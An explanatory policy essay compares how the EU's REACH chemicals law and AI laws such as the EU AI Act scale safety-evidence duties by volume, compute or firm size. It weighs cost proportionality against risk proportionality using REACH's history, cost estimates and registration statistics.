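# Cost Proportionality in Chemical and AI Evidence Duties

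## What evidence do chemical and AI rules demand, and what does "proportionate" mean?

Cost proportionality is the principle that the cost of legally required safety evidence should be in keeping with the commercial value of the product or the means of the firm that sells it. The European Union built this principle into REACH, its main law on industrial chemicals. A company that sells a few tonnes of a substance a year must provide far less safety data than one that sells thousands of tonnes. When the European Commission proposed the law in 2003, it justified this difference in part by arguing that a fixed testing bill could exceed what a low-volume product earned. Some laws on artificial intelligence (AI) now similarly exempt smaller developers from duties to test their models for dangerous abilities, or lighten those duties. A different principle, risk proportionality, holds that the evidence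 should be in keeping with the harm the product could do. Both principles support requiring little evidence for a cheap, harmless product, but they conflict when a cheap product is dangerous.

### Registration under REACH

REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals) is the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006). Its central rule, Article 5, is headed "No data, no market". Unless an exemption applies, companies may not make a substance in the EU, or place it on the market there, until they have registered it. To register, a maker or importer files a dossier on the substance's identity, uses, hazards and safe handling with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). The duty applies once a company makes or imports at least one tonne of the substance a year.

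Under the previous rules, companies had to test a new substance once they sold 10 kilograms of it, according to the European Parliament's *Registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals (REACH)* (2003), a summary of the Commission's proposal. Substances already on the market in September 1981, which made up more than 99% of the total volume, were exempt. REACH raised the threshold for new chemicals a hundredfold and brought old and new ones into a single system.

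Above the floor, the data required depend on four tonnage bands, each of which adds to the requirements of the band below. The requirements in the annexes, as amended by the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2021/979* (2021), include in vitro studies of eye irritation at one tonne, a 28-day toxicity study at 10 tonnes, a 90-day study at 100 tonnes, and further studies of reproductive toxicity at 1,000 tonnes.

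| Yearly volume per registrant | Standard data | Chemical safety report |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 tonnes | Annex VII, or only its physicochemical part for some older substances | No |
| 10–100 tonnes | Annexes VII and VIII | Yes |
| 100–1,000 tonnes | Annexes VII and VIII, plus testing proposals for Annex IX | Yes |
| Over 1,000 tonnes | Annexes VII and VIII, plus testing proposals for Annexes IX and X | Yes |

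ECHA's *Guidance in a Nutshell* (2017) describes new studies as a last resort for filling data gaps. Registrants start with existing information, and they may use computer models or data on substances with a similar structure. Before running the Annex IX and X tests, they submit a proposal so that the authorities can stop needless animal testing.

The lowest band requires even less for some substances that were on the market before REACH. Annex III lists criteria for identifying which of these deserve priority. If an older substance does not meet them, the registrant has to supply only physicochemical data, such as flammability and water solubility, as reachonline.eu's *Annex VII* sets out. The registrant must still submit any toxicity data it already has, but it does not have to produce new toxicity data.

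At 10 tonnes, the registrant must also write a chemical safety report. The report starts with the substance's hazards to health and the environment, its physical hazards such as explosion, and its tendency to persist and build up in living things. If the substance is hazardous, the registrant must also estimate how much of it reaches people and the environment in each use, then compare that estimate with a level below which no harm should occur. The risk counts as controlled if exposure stays below that level. Otherwise, the registrant gets better data or tightens the safety measures and repeats the comparison. A company selling nine tonnes files some basic information on exposure but no safety report, even if its own data show that the substance is hazardous.

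Tonnage is counted per company, so if ten importers each bring in nine tonnes of the same substance, all ten fall in the lowest band even though ninety tonnes reach the market.

### Evaluation duties for AI models

The closest AI equivalent to a toxicity study is the dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could carry out, or seriously help with, acts such as cyberattacks or weapons development. The tester gives the model tasks that stand in for the harmful act, such as finding exploitable flaws in software, and compares its score with a threshold chosen beforehand. Developers often add red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour in any way they can think of.

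Methods for evaluating AI are less settled than those for testing chemicals. REACH tests must follow officially recognised methods, and toxicity laboratories must observe good laboratory practice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, still treated it as an open question which AI risk evaluations deserved trust.

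The EU's AI Act makes such tests a legal duty. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) describes two tiers. Nearly all providers of general-purpose models, which can serve many applications, must document their models and have a copyright policy. Providers of models with "systemic risk", typically the most advanced ones, must also evaluate capabilities at set points in development, compare the results with predefined thresholds, and decide whether to release the model, add safeguards or stop. They must then report to the EU's AI Office. REACH adds tests in four steps, whereas the AI Act has one main step and requires these evaluations only for models above it.

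By default, training compute fixes that line. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb puts it at six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens would need about

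6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is just over the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. The drafters of the Act's code of practice expected the upper tier to cover 5 to 15 providers at a time. Soder and Prović reported in July 2025 that the threshold would catch about 33 models, and saw a mismatch with the intended scope. Some of the gap may be an artefact, since one provider can have several models over the line.

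Compute is one of several measures that can determine who has which duties. Bommasani and colleagues sort the possible thresholds by what they measure: the developer (such as its staff), the resources spent on the model (compute or money), the model's performance in tests, or its impact (how many people use it). A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 used a training cost threshold of $100 million. Other AI laws combine compute with the developer's revenue or size.

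Compute is attractive largely because a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas evaluation results exist only once there is a model to evaluate. A law cannot use the result of a dangerous-capability evaluation to decide who has to run one. REACH faces the same difficulty with toxicity, which its tests are meant to measure. Tonnage avoids the problem in the same way as compute, because a company knows roughly how much it plans to sell. Both numbers are proxies for a danger that has not yet been measured. Bommasani and colleagues would use compute, if at all, as an inexpensive first filter for models that may need a closer look.

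### Three meanings of "proportionate"

Both kinds of law promise to be proportionate, and the word covers at least three different promises.

Cost proportionality appears in the recitals of REACH, the numbered reasons at the start of the EU law. Recital 25 of the consolidated text (European Union, 2015) limits the duty to assess a substance to companies above a certain volume, "to enable them to carry the associated burden", so the limit is based on whether a company can pay. One article applies cost proportionality directly. Companies that register the same substance must normally file their data together, but one of them may file separately if joint filing would be "disproportionately costly".

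Recital 34 of REACH ties proportionality to risk. It says the data required should rise with volume because volume indicates how far people and the environment may come into contact with the substance. Risk also determines what a company owes on an intermediate, a substance that a factory converts into another one. The company owes much less information if it keeps the intermediate under strictly controlled conditions, regardless of the substance's price or the maker's finances.

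The legal principle of proportionality limits the EU itself. Under Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union, in *Title I Common Provisions*, EU action may not exceed what is necessary to achieve the aims of the Treaties. ACA-Europe's *Proportionality*, a glossary entry from an association of senior administrative courts, breaks the usual test into three parts: the measure must be suitable for its aim, no less restrictive measure may be available, and the benefit must exceed the harm the measure causes. A company's costs can count in the third part, but the court weighs them against a public benefit rather than against what the product earns.

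A dispute over plastics shows how far the legal principle can diverge from cost proportionality. REACH exempts polymers, the long molecules that make up plastics, from registration, but not monomers, the small molecules that link up to form them. A company that makes or imports a polymer must register a monomer in it if nobody further up the supply chain has done so, the monomer makes up at least 2% of the polymer by weight, and the yearly total reaches one tonne. Four chemical companies challenged this before a court in England, which referred the matter to the European Court of Justice, according to Ecolex, a database of environmental law. The companies argued that the duty was unduly difficult because they struggled to get information from monomer suppliers outside the EU, according to Pharmaceutical Business Review's *European Court Rules Monomers To Be Covered By REACh*. They lost in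 2009. The court found no breach of the proportionality principle, as Heselhaus notes in a commentary on the case. If the companies described their position accurately, the rule was legally proportionate but poorly matched to their ability to get the information.

A law that excused every AI developer with fewer than 250 staff from dangerous-capability evaluations would do reasonably well on cost proportionality, since small companies often lack the people to run such tests. It would do badly on risk proportionality whenever a small team built a powerful model. Bommasani and colleagues regard this as a current problem. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that small developers can produce influential and potentially risky models, and they advise against general thresholds based on the developer.

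Their own definition of proportionate regulation is less careful. Under it, obligations should match the risk, so that organisations have the resources to comply. But matching a duty to the risk does not ensure that an organisation has the resources to meet it. A ten-person company with a very dangerous model would face a large duty and might well be unable to meet it. The definition works only if resources grow with risk, and they give DeepSeek as a case where this may not happen.

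REACH's tonnage bands have a similar ambiguity. Recital 34 first treats volume as a sign of exposure, which concerns risk. It then limits new toxicity testing at 1–10 tonnes to priority substances to soften the effect on low-volume products, which concerns cost. Because the bands serve both purposes, a reader cannot tell from the band alone which one justifies a missing test. The two purposes can require different evidence when price or use varies. If two substances have the same tonnage and uses, but one sells for a hundred times the price of the other, cost proportionality would require more evidence on the expensive one. Risk proportionality would treat them alike, as the tonnage bands do. If the two substances instead have the same tonnage and price, but one is used in a household spray and the other in sealed equipment, risk proportionality would require more evidence on the one in the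 spray, but the bands would still treat them alike.

### Three things called "small"

Arguments for lighter duties often speak of helping "small" players, which can mean a small volume or model, a small firm, or small revenue.

A chemical counts as low-volume when one registrant makes or imports only 1–10 tonnes of it a year, however large that registrant is. A multinational might sell four tonnes of a specialist additive alongside hundreds of other products, while a trading firm with ten employees imports 2,000 tonnes of a common solvent. Only the trading firm is likely to be a micro, small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) under the EU's definition, which is based on staff, turnover and balance sheet. Yet the multinational has the lighter data duty, because its additive falls in a lower tonnage band.

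Two low-volume chemicals can bring in very different revenue. Five tonnes a year bring in €10,000 at €2 a kilogram and €2.5 million at €500 a kilogram. The same test could cost several years' revenue from the cheaper substance but only a small fraction of a year's revenue from the more expensive one.

AI adds a complication because a "small model" can mean one with few parameters or one trained with little compute, and neither implies a small developer or a weak model. QwQ-32B has only 32 billion parameters, but Bommasani and colleagues listed it among the most capable models of March 2025, and its developer, Alibaba, is one of China's largest companies. They also point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI may look fairly small by headcount, while a test of company size could cover a huge firm from another industry that is only experimenting with AI.

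Revenue is an unreliable measure of a company's resources in this industry as well. An AI laboratory can raise billions from investors before it sells anything, so a revenue threshold would exempt it from evaluations it could easily afford.

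## Why did the EU tie testing costs to a chemical's commercial value?

The European Commission asked for less data on low-volume chemicals because it feared that full testing would push useful ones off the market. The EU took from 2001 to 2006 to settle how much less to require, and the reasons changed during that time.

### From the White Paper to the 2003 proposal

In its *Strategy for a future Chemicals Policy* (2001), the White Paper that set out the plan for REACH, the European Commission wrote that nobody could, or should, keep testing chemicals until every hazard was known. Test methods had limits, and testing made animals suffer and cost money. The Commission concluded that new knowledge should bring "proportionate benefits in terms of managing risks". This mattered most for low-volume substances, "where extensive testing is not compensated by the income from sales".

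One standard compares the cost of a test with the harm it helps to prevent, and the other compares it with the maker's sales. Testing a potent allergen that earns very little would be justified under the first standard but not the second. The Commission treated income from sales as a special case of proportionate benefit, but did not explain why a product's income should indicate how useful the knowledge from testing it would be.

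Under the old law, a new substance needed a standard package of tests, called the "base set", once sales reached one tonne. The European Commission estimated that this cost about €85,000 per substance, and that the packages for higher volumes cost about €250,000 and €325,000. It counted some 30,000 older substances on the market above one tonne, 20,000 of them at 1–10 tonnes. Running the base set on those 20,000 from scratch would have cost €1.7 billion, while the Commission expected testing for all 30,000 to cost €2.1 billion. It proposed instead to start the base set at 10 tonnes and generally limit testing below that to in vitro methods, which use cells or tissue rather than live animals.

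In May 2003 the Commission published a draft law online for comment. It required every maker, importer and downstream user (a company that uses chemicals in its own work or products) to carry out chemical safety assessments. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2003)644-1* (2003) records critics' objection that this went beyond the White Paper. More than 6,000 responses arrived in eight weeks, 42% of them from industry. Companies, some member states and many foreign trading partners complained about excessive costs, particularly for low-volume chemicals.

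The proposal that followed in October was much cheaper. The Commission no longer required a chemical safety report below 10 tonnes and reduced testing at 1–10 tonnes. It also exempted polymers from registration, asked for less information on intermediates transported under strict control, and sharply limited the assessments required of downstream users. In a memo that month, the European Commission (2003) estimated the direct costs to the chemicals industry at some €2.3 billion over 11 years, over €10 billion less than for the internet draft. A Commission speech reposted by SeedQuest put the reduction at 80%, which is consistent with the memo's figures.

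Low-volume relief accounts for only part of that saving, since the same revision also removed polymers and most of the work for downstream users. The remaining cost estimate depended on regulators accepting computer models in place of some laboratory tests, and the Commission warned that slow progress on this could add €0.9 billion. The estimate proved too low, by nearly half according to Pelkmans, Schrefler and Gubbels (2013) in *The Consequences of REACH for SMEs*.

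### The argument in four premises

The fullest statement of the reasoning is in the European Commission's *Extended Impact Assessment* (2003), which accompanied the October proposal. The Commission did not set it out as a formal argument, but it comes down to four premises:

1. The costs of testing and registration are largely fixed per substance.
2. If they exceed what the substance can earn, its maker withdraws it.
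3. Withdrawal harms the companies that use the substance, and it harms innovation.
4. Asking for less data at low volumes does not reduce the protection of health and the environment.

If all four premises are true, lighter duties at low volumes spare industry a loss, and the public loses nothing. Without the last premise, the other three show only that testing low-volume chemicals is expensive, and lawmakers would still have to weigh that expense against the harm that testing could prevent.

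Costs per tonne would be higher for substances below 100 tonnes than for high-volume ones, and the European Commission thought these costs "could be unaffordable even if spread over several years". It saw the greatest risk of withdrawal at 1–10 tonnes, the range with the most substances. It cut the testing requirements and the safety report for that range, which brought the total cost per tonne to the same order as at 10–100 tonnes.

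### What registration would cost

Two German research institutes, Fraunhofer ISI and Ökopol, estimated the cost for each tonnage band in the German Federal Environmental Agency's *Analysis of the costs and benefits of the new EU chemicals policy* (2004). They started from the cost scenarios behind the Commission's assessment and adjusted the lowest band for the late cuts, which had removed the exposure assessment, the biodegradation test, the algae test and a second test for gene mutations.

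| Yearly volume | Average cost per substance | Of which testing | Cost per kilogram of one year's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 tonnes | €13,100 | €7,700 | €13.1 at 1 tonne, €1.3 at 10 |
| 10–100 tonnes | €83,750 | €73,100 | €8.4 at 10 tonnes, €0.8 at 100 |
| 100–1,000 tonnes | €201,130 | €163,000 | €2.0 at 100 tonnes, €0.2 at 1,000 |
| Over 1,000 tonnes | €252,450 | €208,000 | €0.25 or less |

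These figures support the premise that costs are largely fixed. Within a band, a company selling one tonne faces the same average registration cost as a company selling nine. The cost rises in higher bands because the law requires more tests, but it rises far more slowly than volume. Registering a substance sold at 1,000 tonnes costs about 19 times as much as registering one sold at one tonne.

The cost still depends on whether the maker already has usable studies, whether it can borrow results from similar substances, and how many companies share the expense. For 10–100 tonnes, the German Federal Environmental Agency gives a range of €51,150 to €162,650. At 1–10 tonnes it is only €12,100 to €14,100, because few expensive tests remain. A new substance with no earlier studies could cost more. In September 2004 Alun Michael, a minister in the UK's environment department, told Parliament that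 the cost of notifying a new substance at 1–10 tonnes was about £100,000 and could fall to around £30,000 under the proposal, according to Hansard (2004).

The table also supports the Commission's claim about cost per tonne. At the bottom of the two lowest bands, the costs are €13.1 and €8.4 per kilogram, which are of the same order. If the €85,000 base set had applied from one tonne, the cost at that tonnage would have been €85 per kilogram, about ten times the figure at 10 tonnes.

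But cost per tonne leaves out the substance's price, so it is a rough guide to what a maker can afford. The German researchers interviewed 24 companies that make or use detergents and paints. Detergent ingredients sold for €0.7 to €3 a kilogram, and paint ingredients for €5 to €23. At one tonne a year, registration would cost over four times the annual sales of even the most expensive detergent ingredient, but a little over half the annual sales of the most expensive paint ingredient. The Commission was concerned with commercial value and used volume as a proxy for it.

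### When a maker keeps selling

The European Commission described registration as an investment decision. For every substance, the producer either pays for testing and keeps selling, or withdraws. In symbols, a maker that wants to earn its money back keeps the substance if

C < m × p × q × D.

Here C is the one-off cost of registration, m is the profit margin (profit as a share of sales), p is the price per kilogram and q is the number of kilograms sold per year. D is the discount factor for the years of sale. It adds up those years but gives later ones less weight, because money that arrives later is worth less to the company. For T years of sales and a discount rate r,

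D = (1 − (1 + r)^−T) / r.

With no discounting, D is simply the number of years.

Suppose a company sells 2 tonnes of a chemical a year at €20 a kilogram with a 10% margin. It earns €4,000 a year on sales of €40,000. Without discounting, it recovers the average bill of €13,100 for 1–10 tonnes in 3.3 years. If it had to supply the data that REACH requires at 10–100 tonnes, which costs €83,750, it would need 21 years. A company that sells 2,000 tonnes of a bulk chemical a year at €1 a kilogram with the same margin earns €200,000 a year, so it recovers its much larger bill of €252,450 in about 1.3 years.

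At a discount rate of 5%, a profit of €4,000 a year is worth €80,000 today even if it continues forever. The company would therefore never recover €83,750, but it would recover the €13,100 cost of the lighter duties in 3.7 years. It would have a financial reason to keep the substance on the market only if the lighter duties applied.

The relief may not be enough for a cheap substance. At €2 a kilogram and the same margin, 2 tonnes earn €400 a year, so the company would need 33 years to recover even the reduced bill. At 10 tonnes it would need 6.6 years. The relief mostly helps mid-priced and expensive substances, and makers of the most expensive ones could often have paid for more tests anyway.

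The bands can also discourage companies from selling more. A company that raises sales of its €20 substance from 9 to 11 tonnes gains another €4,000 of profit a year but owes €70,650 more in registration costs. Earning that back would take almost 18 years, so the company has good reason to stay below 10 tonnes.

A maker can also raise its price. If the company selling 2 tonnes could charge €22 per kilogram instead of €20 without losing customers, its profit would double to €8,000 a year and it would recover the €13,100 in 1.6 years. Everyone the German researchers interviewed doubted that they could pass such costs on. The German Federal Environmental Agency was less pessimistic because it thought a customer may accept a higher price when the alternative is losing the product. By the companies' own figures, replacing a substance had cost them between €10,000 and €150,000, so a single dependent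 customer might do better to pay the whole €13,100 bill.

The European Commission similarly noted that customers could do the testing themselves to keep a substance they valued. But it also recognized that when a substance passes through many hands before reaching its final users, and suppliers keep their recipes secret, the maker may not know how much anyone needs it. The maker may then withdraw a substance that is worth more to its users than the tests would cost. Small firms that cannot easily borrow are more likely to do so. This is a better argument for relief than the simple one about income, because the market would not correct the loss. It does not apply to every low-volume chemical, though, and the Commission expected REACH to remove only 1–2% of substances, far fewer than industry's studies suggested.

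### What users would lose

Chemical companies mostly sell ready-made mixtures, which may contain from 5 to 500 ingredients. When one ingredient becomes unavailable, manufacturers may have to reformulate a whole range of products, and some of the new versions may work less well. The European Commission knew of documented cases but could not predict how common they would be.

Its main example was textiles. Dyes and other textile chemicals typically sell in volumes of 1–100 tonnes with low margins, which makes a fixed testing bill hard to recover. A mill could replace some dyes itself, but not the specialised finishing agents that make cloth resist dirt or need little ironing. At a workshop in September 2003, however, industry participants said makers would withdraw a product only when it was no longer profitable, for instance because a close substitute existed. In that case users lose much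 less. The Commission also thought some users might benefit if suppliers dropped near-duplicates and made the remaining products more cheaply in larger batches.

The link between relief and innovation is weaker. Because the old rules required tests only on new substances, companies had a reason to stick with old ones. More than half of the new substances that companies notified sold at under one tonne, and REACH's higher threshold would free those from registration altogether. But the companies interviewed for the German Federal Environmental Agency doubted that the lighter duties between one and ten tonnes would encourage new products. They assumed that a commercially worthwhile substance would pass ten tonnes and need the fuller data anyway.

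Whether withdrawal is harmful also depends on why it happens. The German researchers argued that REACH has already achieved one of its main aims if makers drop substances because they are dangerous. If the only reason is the cost of testing, REACH has failed in that aim and left manufacturers with fewer ingredients. A fixed testing bill removes the least profitable substances regardless of danger, so it can remove a harmless dye and leave a hazardous solvent on sale. This is a reason for relief at low volumes, but such relief also applies regardless of danger, so it keeps a hazardous low-volume dye on the market with less testing.

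### Less data, equal protection?

The European Commission usually asserted the fourth premise without arguing for it. In its discussion of proportionality, it said that the lighter regime would cut costs "without diminishing the protection of health and the environment". It used almost the same words when introducing the cuts that followed the internet consultation. It gave no supporting evidence in either place.

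It did offer parts of an argument elsewhere. Companies could skip a test if they had the information from another source, or if the way people used a substance made the test unnecessary. Computer models that predict toxicity from a molecule's structure were due to be ready before the low-volume deadlines. The Commission would also review the low-volume requirements after six years. None of this quite establishes the premise. Waivers are available at high volumes too, so they cannot explain why low volumes need less data. The models were only expected to be ready in time, and the review would come after companies had spent years registering chemicals with the smaller data set.

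In its explanatory memorandum, the European Commission gave the more direct reason, also found in recital 34 of the law, that tonnage indicates potential exposure. If fewer people come into contact with a substance, a gap in its data should matter less. This argument from risk is reasonable on average, but it supports only the claim that less protection is at stake with low-volume chemicals, not that no protection is lost. In the same document, the Commission said that the data requirements balance the cost to industry against the likely benefits to health and the environment. That balance means accepting that some useful information will go uncollected. A table on innovation in the impact assessment also includes the concession that REACH "is no real risk-contingent system".

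The Commission's phrase is defensible for older substances, most of which had never been systematically tested. Even a short list of tests would add to what was known about them, so protection could only improve compared with the old law. The phrase is doubtful for new substances, because the old law had required the base set of tests from one tonne and the proposal reduced that requirement.

The Commission had little chance of settling the question with numbers. To illustrate the possible benefits of REACH, it assumed that chemicals cause 1% of all disease and that the law would deal with a tenth of that, which gave an estimate of about 4,500 lives saved a year. It did not divide this estimate between tonnage bands, so the estimate does not show how much of the benefit would be lost by testing less at 1–10 tonnes. The Commission could not easily have done better, because it did not know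 how many untested substances were dangerous.

Besides limiting costs, the Commission wanted to avoid animal tests on low-volume chemicals as far as possible. Its scientific committee on toxicity warned that the planned animal tests would not yield enough information to avoid risks and that more were needed. The Commission replied that strong public pressure to limit animal testing had kept it from adding more. A missing test at 1–10 tonnes may therefore reflect concern for animals as much as for a maker's income. In 2004 the German Federal Environmental Agency judged the remaining data insufficient to identify hazards systematically.

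### The 1–10 tonne rules in the final law

The 2003 proposal required the same short list of data for every substance in the lowest volume band. In the second half of 2005, the UK chaired the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate EU laws. *REACH*, the UK Presidency's amended text of the regulation, proposed requiring the full list only for substances that met simple criteria of concern, based on what was known about their properties, uses and likely exposure. For other low-volume substances, companies would supply whatever information they already had.

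Since fewer substances would need the full list of tests, the UK Presidency could make it longer. It added tests for acute toxicity, biodegradation and toxicity to algae. The Commission had cut the biodegradation and algae tests in 2003. The German researchers had recommended adding acute toxicity and biodegradation because these tests would not greatly increase the burden.

The law adopted in 2006 follows this design. Annex III contains the criteria, and Annex VII contains the list, including the three added tests. But the law limits the exemption to older substances and still requires physicochemical data on them. The compromise made the requirements in this band depend partly on risk, where the Commission had lightened them largely because of cost. Two substances with the same sales can now have different testing costs because one looks more dangerous. However, the criteria rely only on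 existing knowledge, and little was known about many older substances.

Lawmakers kept the exemption from the chemical safety report for substances below 10 tonnes, but told the Commission to review it. The text, as quoted by EU Monitor, set an early deadline of 1 June 2014 for CMR substances, those known or presumed to cause cancer, gene mutations or reproductive harm. The Commission had to consider the reports' cost to makers and importers, how that cost would spread along the supply chain, and the reports' benefits for health and the environment. In 2003 it had maintained that exempting low-volume chemicals would not weaken protection, but it had not compared these costs and benefits.

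## How heavy was the burden on low-volume chemicals?

Registering a low-volume chemical appears to have cost companies more than the European Commission forecast, but the economic disaster that some industry groups predicted did not happen. Some manufacturers dropped substances because of registration, mainly speciality chemicals with small sales and thin margins. It is unclear how many substances disappeared from the EU market, because the surveys counted affected companies rather than lost substances.

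### What the forecasters expected

Industry associations paid for the studies with the highest forecasts. In 2002 the consultancy Arthur D. Little, working for the Federation of German Industries, predicted that the planned law would cost Germany between 0.4% and 6.4% of its GDP, depending on the scenario. Mercer, a consultancy working for the French chemical industry's association, predicted that France would lose hundreds of thousands of jobs. Both consultancies extrapolated from companies' expected losses to the national economy.

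Even the mildest German scenario implied a loss of over €8 billion a year, while the Commission expected direct costs of only €2.3 billion for the whole EU over 11 years. Nearly all the predicted damage therefore came from knock-on effects, such as factories cutting production because they could no longer get an ingredient. Most of that damage disappears if factories can buy substitutes.

The Commission, which had its own proposal to defend, used an economic model to forecast that makers would withdraw 1–2% of substances because registration would make them unprofitable. These substances sold less than average, so they made up only about 0.5% of the market by value. *The True Costs of REACH* (Ackerman and Massey, 2004), a study for the Nordic Council of Ministers, used costs per substance to estimate direct costs of €3.5 billion over 11 years. That was about 1.5 times the Commission's figure,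 but still less than 0.1% of the industry's sales.

In March 2004 the Commission and two industry associations agreed to study individual companies instead. The main result was KPMG's *REACH – further work on impact assessment* (2005). Trade groups for chemicals, cars, packaging, electronics and raw materials paid for it, and independent experts hired by the Commission checked the interviews. Two environmental organisations on the working group, EEB and WWF, did not endorse the method or the assumed testing costs.

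KPMG started with products such as engine oil, paint and ink, and traced their ingredients back to the suppliers. It called a substance "vulnerable" if testing and registration would cost more than the present value of its future profits, the same comparison as C < m × p × q × D. It applied this test to 74 substances in the car and packaging supply chains and found 10 vulnerable. Only two of the 10 were critical to a customer's product, and one of those belonged to a package of substances that was still profitable as a whole.

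The results were worse at one small supplier, where KPMG could examine more than half of the portfolio and 17% of the substances were vulnerable, almost all of them at 1–100 tonnes. KPMG did not intend anyone to generalise from such percentages. The 17% also depends on an assumed cost of €162,723 at 10–100 tonnes, about twice the average in the German study. KPMG's figure was high because it assumed that computer models would replace few tests. At 1–10 tonnes, its assumed cost of €14,602 was close to the German figure.

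Makers would not necessarily drop a vulnerable substance. Suppliers told KPMG that they also considered their customers, who did not want to reformulate and reapprove their products. The suppliers expected to talk to buyers first and then drop mainly old or strategically unimportant substances. According to the Luxembourg Presidency (2005), which hosted a workshop on the results, the Commission thought substances below 100 tonnes were the most likely to become unprofitable but saw little sign that makers would withdraw critical ones. It could not rule out limited withdrawals where suppliers and users communicated poorly.

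Forecasts of how many chemicals would be lost depended heavily on whether they counted every substance a company dropped or only those that left the market. In an interview for the German Federal Environmental Agency study, a maker of surfactants, the cleaning agents in detergents, had analysed his portfolio and expected not to register 40% of his substances. Only 5–10% of those would leave the market completely, because other companies would keep selling the rest. That is 2–4% of his portfolio, not far from the Commission's 1–2% for the whole market. A forecast based on his 40% would have exaggerated the loss to users at least tenfold, although users would still have had fewer suppliers.

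### What registration cost

Companies registered existing substances in three waves, starting with the largest volumes. The table compares the European Commission's 2003 forecast, adjusted for inflation, with later estimates. It draws on two Commission reports, *Commission General Report on the operation of REACH* (2018) and *Monitoring the Impacts of REACH on Innovation, Competitiveness and SMEs* (2015). The consultancy CSES and its partners surveyed companies for the 2015 report.

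| Yearly volume | Deadline | 2003 forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 tonnes | 2010 | €1,150 million | €2,100 million |
| 100–1,000 tonnes | 2013 | €583 million | €459 million |
| 10–100 tonnes | 2018 | €581 million | up to €1,136 million |
| 1–10 tonnes | 2018 | €295 million | €228 million |

The last two estimates are projections CSES made three years before the deadline. The high figure for 10–100 tonnes is a worst case, in which regulators do not accept computer predictions or data from similar substances in time. The 2010 figure is also uncertain, ranging from €1.1 billion to €4.1 billion. It includes payments between companies for existing data, which the European Commission had left out of its forecast. Such a payment is a cost to one company and income to another, so the Commission put the net cost of the first two deadlines at about €2.3 billion.

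*Industry predicted the costs of REACH they were wrong*, by ChemSec, a group that campaigns against hazardous chemicals, puts the total cost, including the overruns, at €3 billion, about €22 billion less than the European chemical industry association had predicted. The €3 billion is 0.048% of the industry's sales over the same eleven years. But bulk chemicals with enormous sales dominate this average, so it doesn't show whether a company making two tonnes of a dye a year could afford to register it.

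For that, the best evidence is what companies told CSES they had paid per substance:

| Yearly volume | Median, all firms | Average, SMEs | Average, large firms | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 tonnes | €20,000 | €40,309 | €32,825 | 19 |
| 10–100 tonnes | €45,000 | €73,250 | €69,839 | 24 |
| 100–1,000 tonnes | €50,000 | €63,723 | €88,603 | 86 |
| Over 1,000 tonnes | €63,886 | €86,733 | €80,619 | 43 |

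Each figure covers only one company's share of the cost for a substance, whereas the 2003 forecast covered the whole substance. In the three higher bands, companies typically paid much less than the forecast, partly because they shared the cost. At 1–10 tonnes, the median company paid €20,000 for its share alone, more than the inflation-adjusted forecast of €15,784 for the whole substance.

This evidence is weak because only 19 companies answered for the lowest band, five of them SMEs. They also registered years before the 2018 deadline, so their substances may not have been typical. The average cost for SMEs at 1–10 tonnes is about a fifth higher than for large firms, but the medians are almost the same, at €20,000 and €19,333, so a few expensive cases may account for the difference. CSES concluded only that costs per substance might be slightly higher for SMEs.

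The extra cost matters most for substances with small profits. The company in the earlier example makes a profit of €4,000 a year from selling 2 tonnes at €20 a kilogram. It would need five years to recover €20,000, compared with 3.3 years for the €13,100 in the German study. At €2 a kilogram, it would need 50 years to recover €20,000.

CSES also found that testing made up a smaller share of costs than the Commission had expected. At 100–1,000 tonnes, the Commission had forecast that testing would be 70% of the cost of a substance, but in the survey, tests and access to existing data made up only 22%. Companies spent over twice as much as expected on preparing dossiers, dealing with customers and coordinating with other registrants. This limits what lighter data requirements can achieve, because a company that skips a test still has to do most of the paperwork. The limit is probably tighter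 at 1–10 tonnes, where even the Commission had expected testing to be only half of the cost.

Testing may have been cheap because companies' dossiers were incomplete. CSES suggested that either companies already had more data than expected or their dossiers had gaps, and it found supporting evidence only for the gaps. German authorities had screened 1,932 dossiers on substances above 1,000 tonnes and judged 58% of them non-compliant. If the same was true at lower volumes, some of the apparent saving came from required tests that companies had not yet done.

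### How many substances companies registered

The deadline for substances at 1–100 tonnes was 31 May 2018. ECHA's *REACH 2018 registration statistics* (2018) reports 32,515 completed registrations from 5,314 companies, covering 10,708 substances, of which 7,462 were new to the register. About 1% of the dossiers had failed by the end of August, although several hundred companies had received extra time, mostly because their test data were not ready.

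SMEs made up a quarter of the companies but filed only 16% of the registrations. Large companies filed about seven each on average, and micro-enterprises two. Most of the companies that benefited from lighter duties at these volumes were therefore large ones, which could spread the cost over many other products. ECHA's figures do not separate 1–10 tonnes from 10–100 tonnes, so the share of SMEs in the lowest band could differ.

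Over all three deadlines, companies registered far fewer substances than expected. ECHA had projected 30,000, and the total was about 21,550, according to ICIS's *Fewer chemicals registered than expected in EU as Reach passes final milestone* (2018). But companies submitted almost as many dossiers as forecast, 88,319 against a predicted 90,000, according to 3E, a compliance information company. That is about four dossiers per substance instead of the expected three.

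The shortfall of some 8,400 substances, or 28% of the forecast, is not directly comparable with the Commission's 1–2% because it is not a count of withdrawals. The forecast of 30,000 matches the Commission's 2001 estimate, and some of those substances may have left the market before REACH or never reached one tonne per company. Other manufacturers may have cut their output below one tonne, which keeps a substance on sale but off the register.

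The 2013 deadline shows how misleading such a gap can be. Companies had told ECHA that they intended to register 3,103 substances at 100–1,000 tonnes. They failed to register 933 (30%) of these in time, but they registered 828 others that nobody had announced, so the total was only 3% lower than planned. Some of the 933 may have moved to a lower tonnage band with a later deadline.

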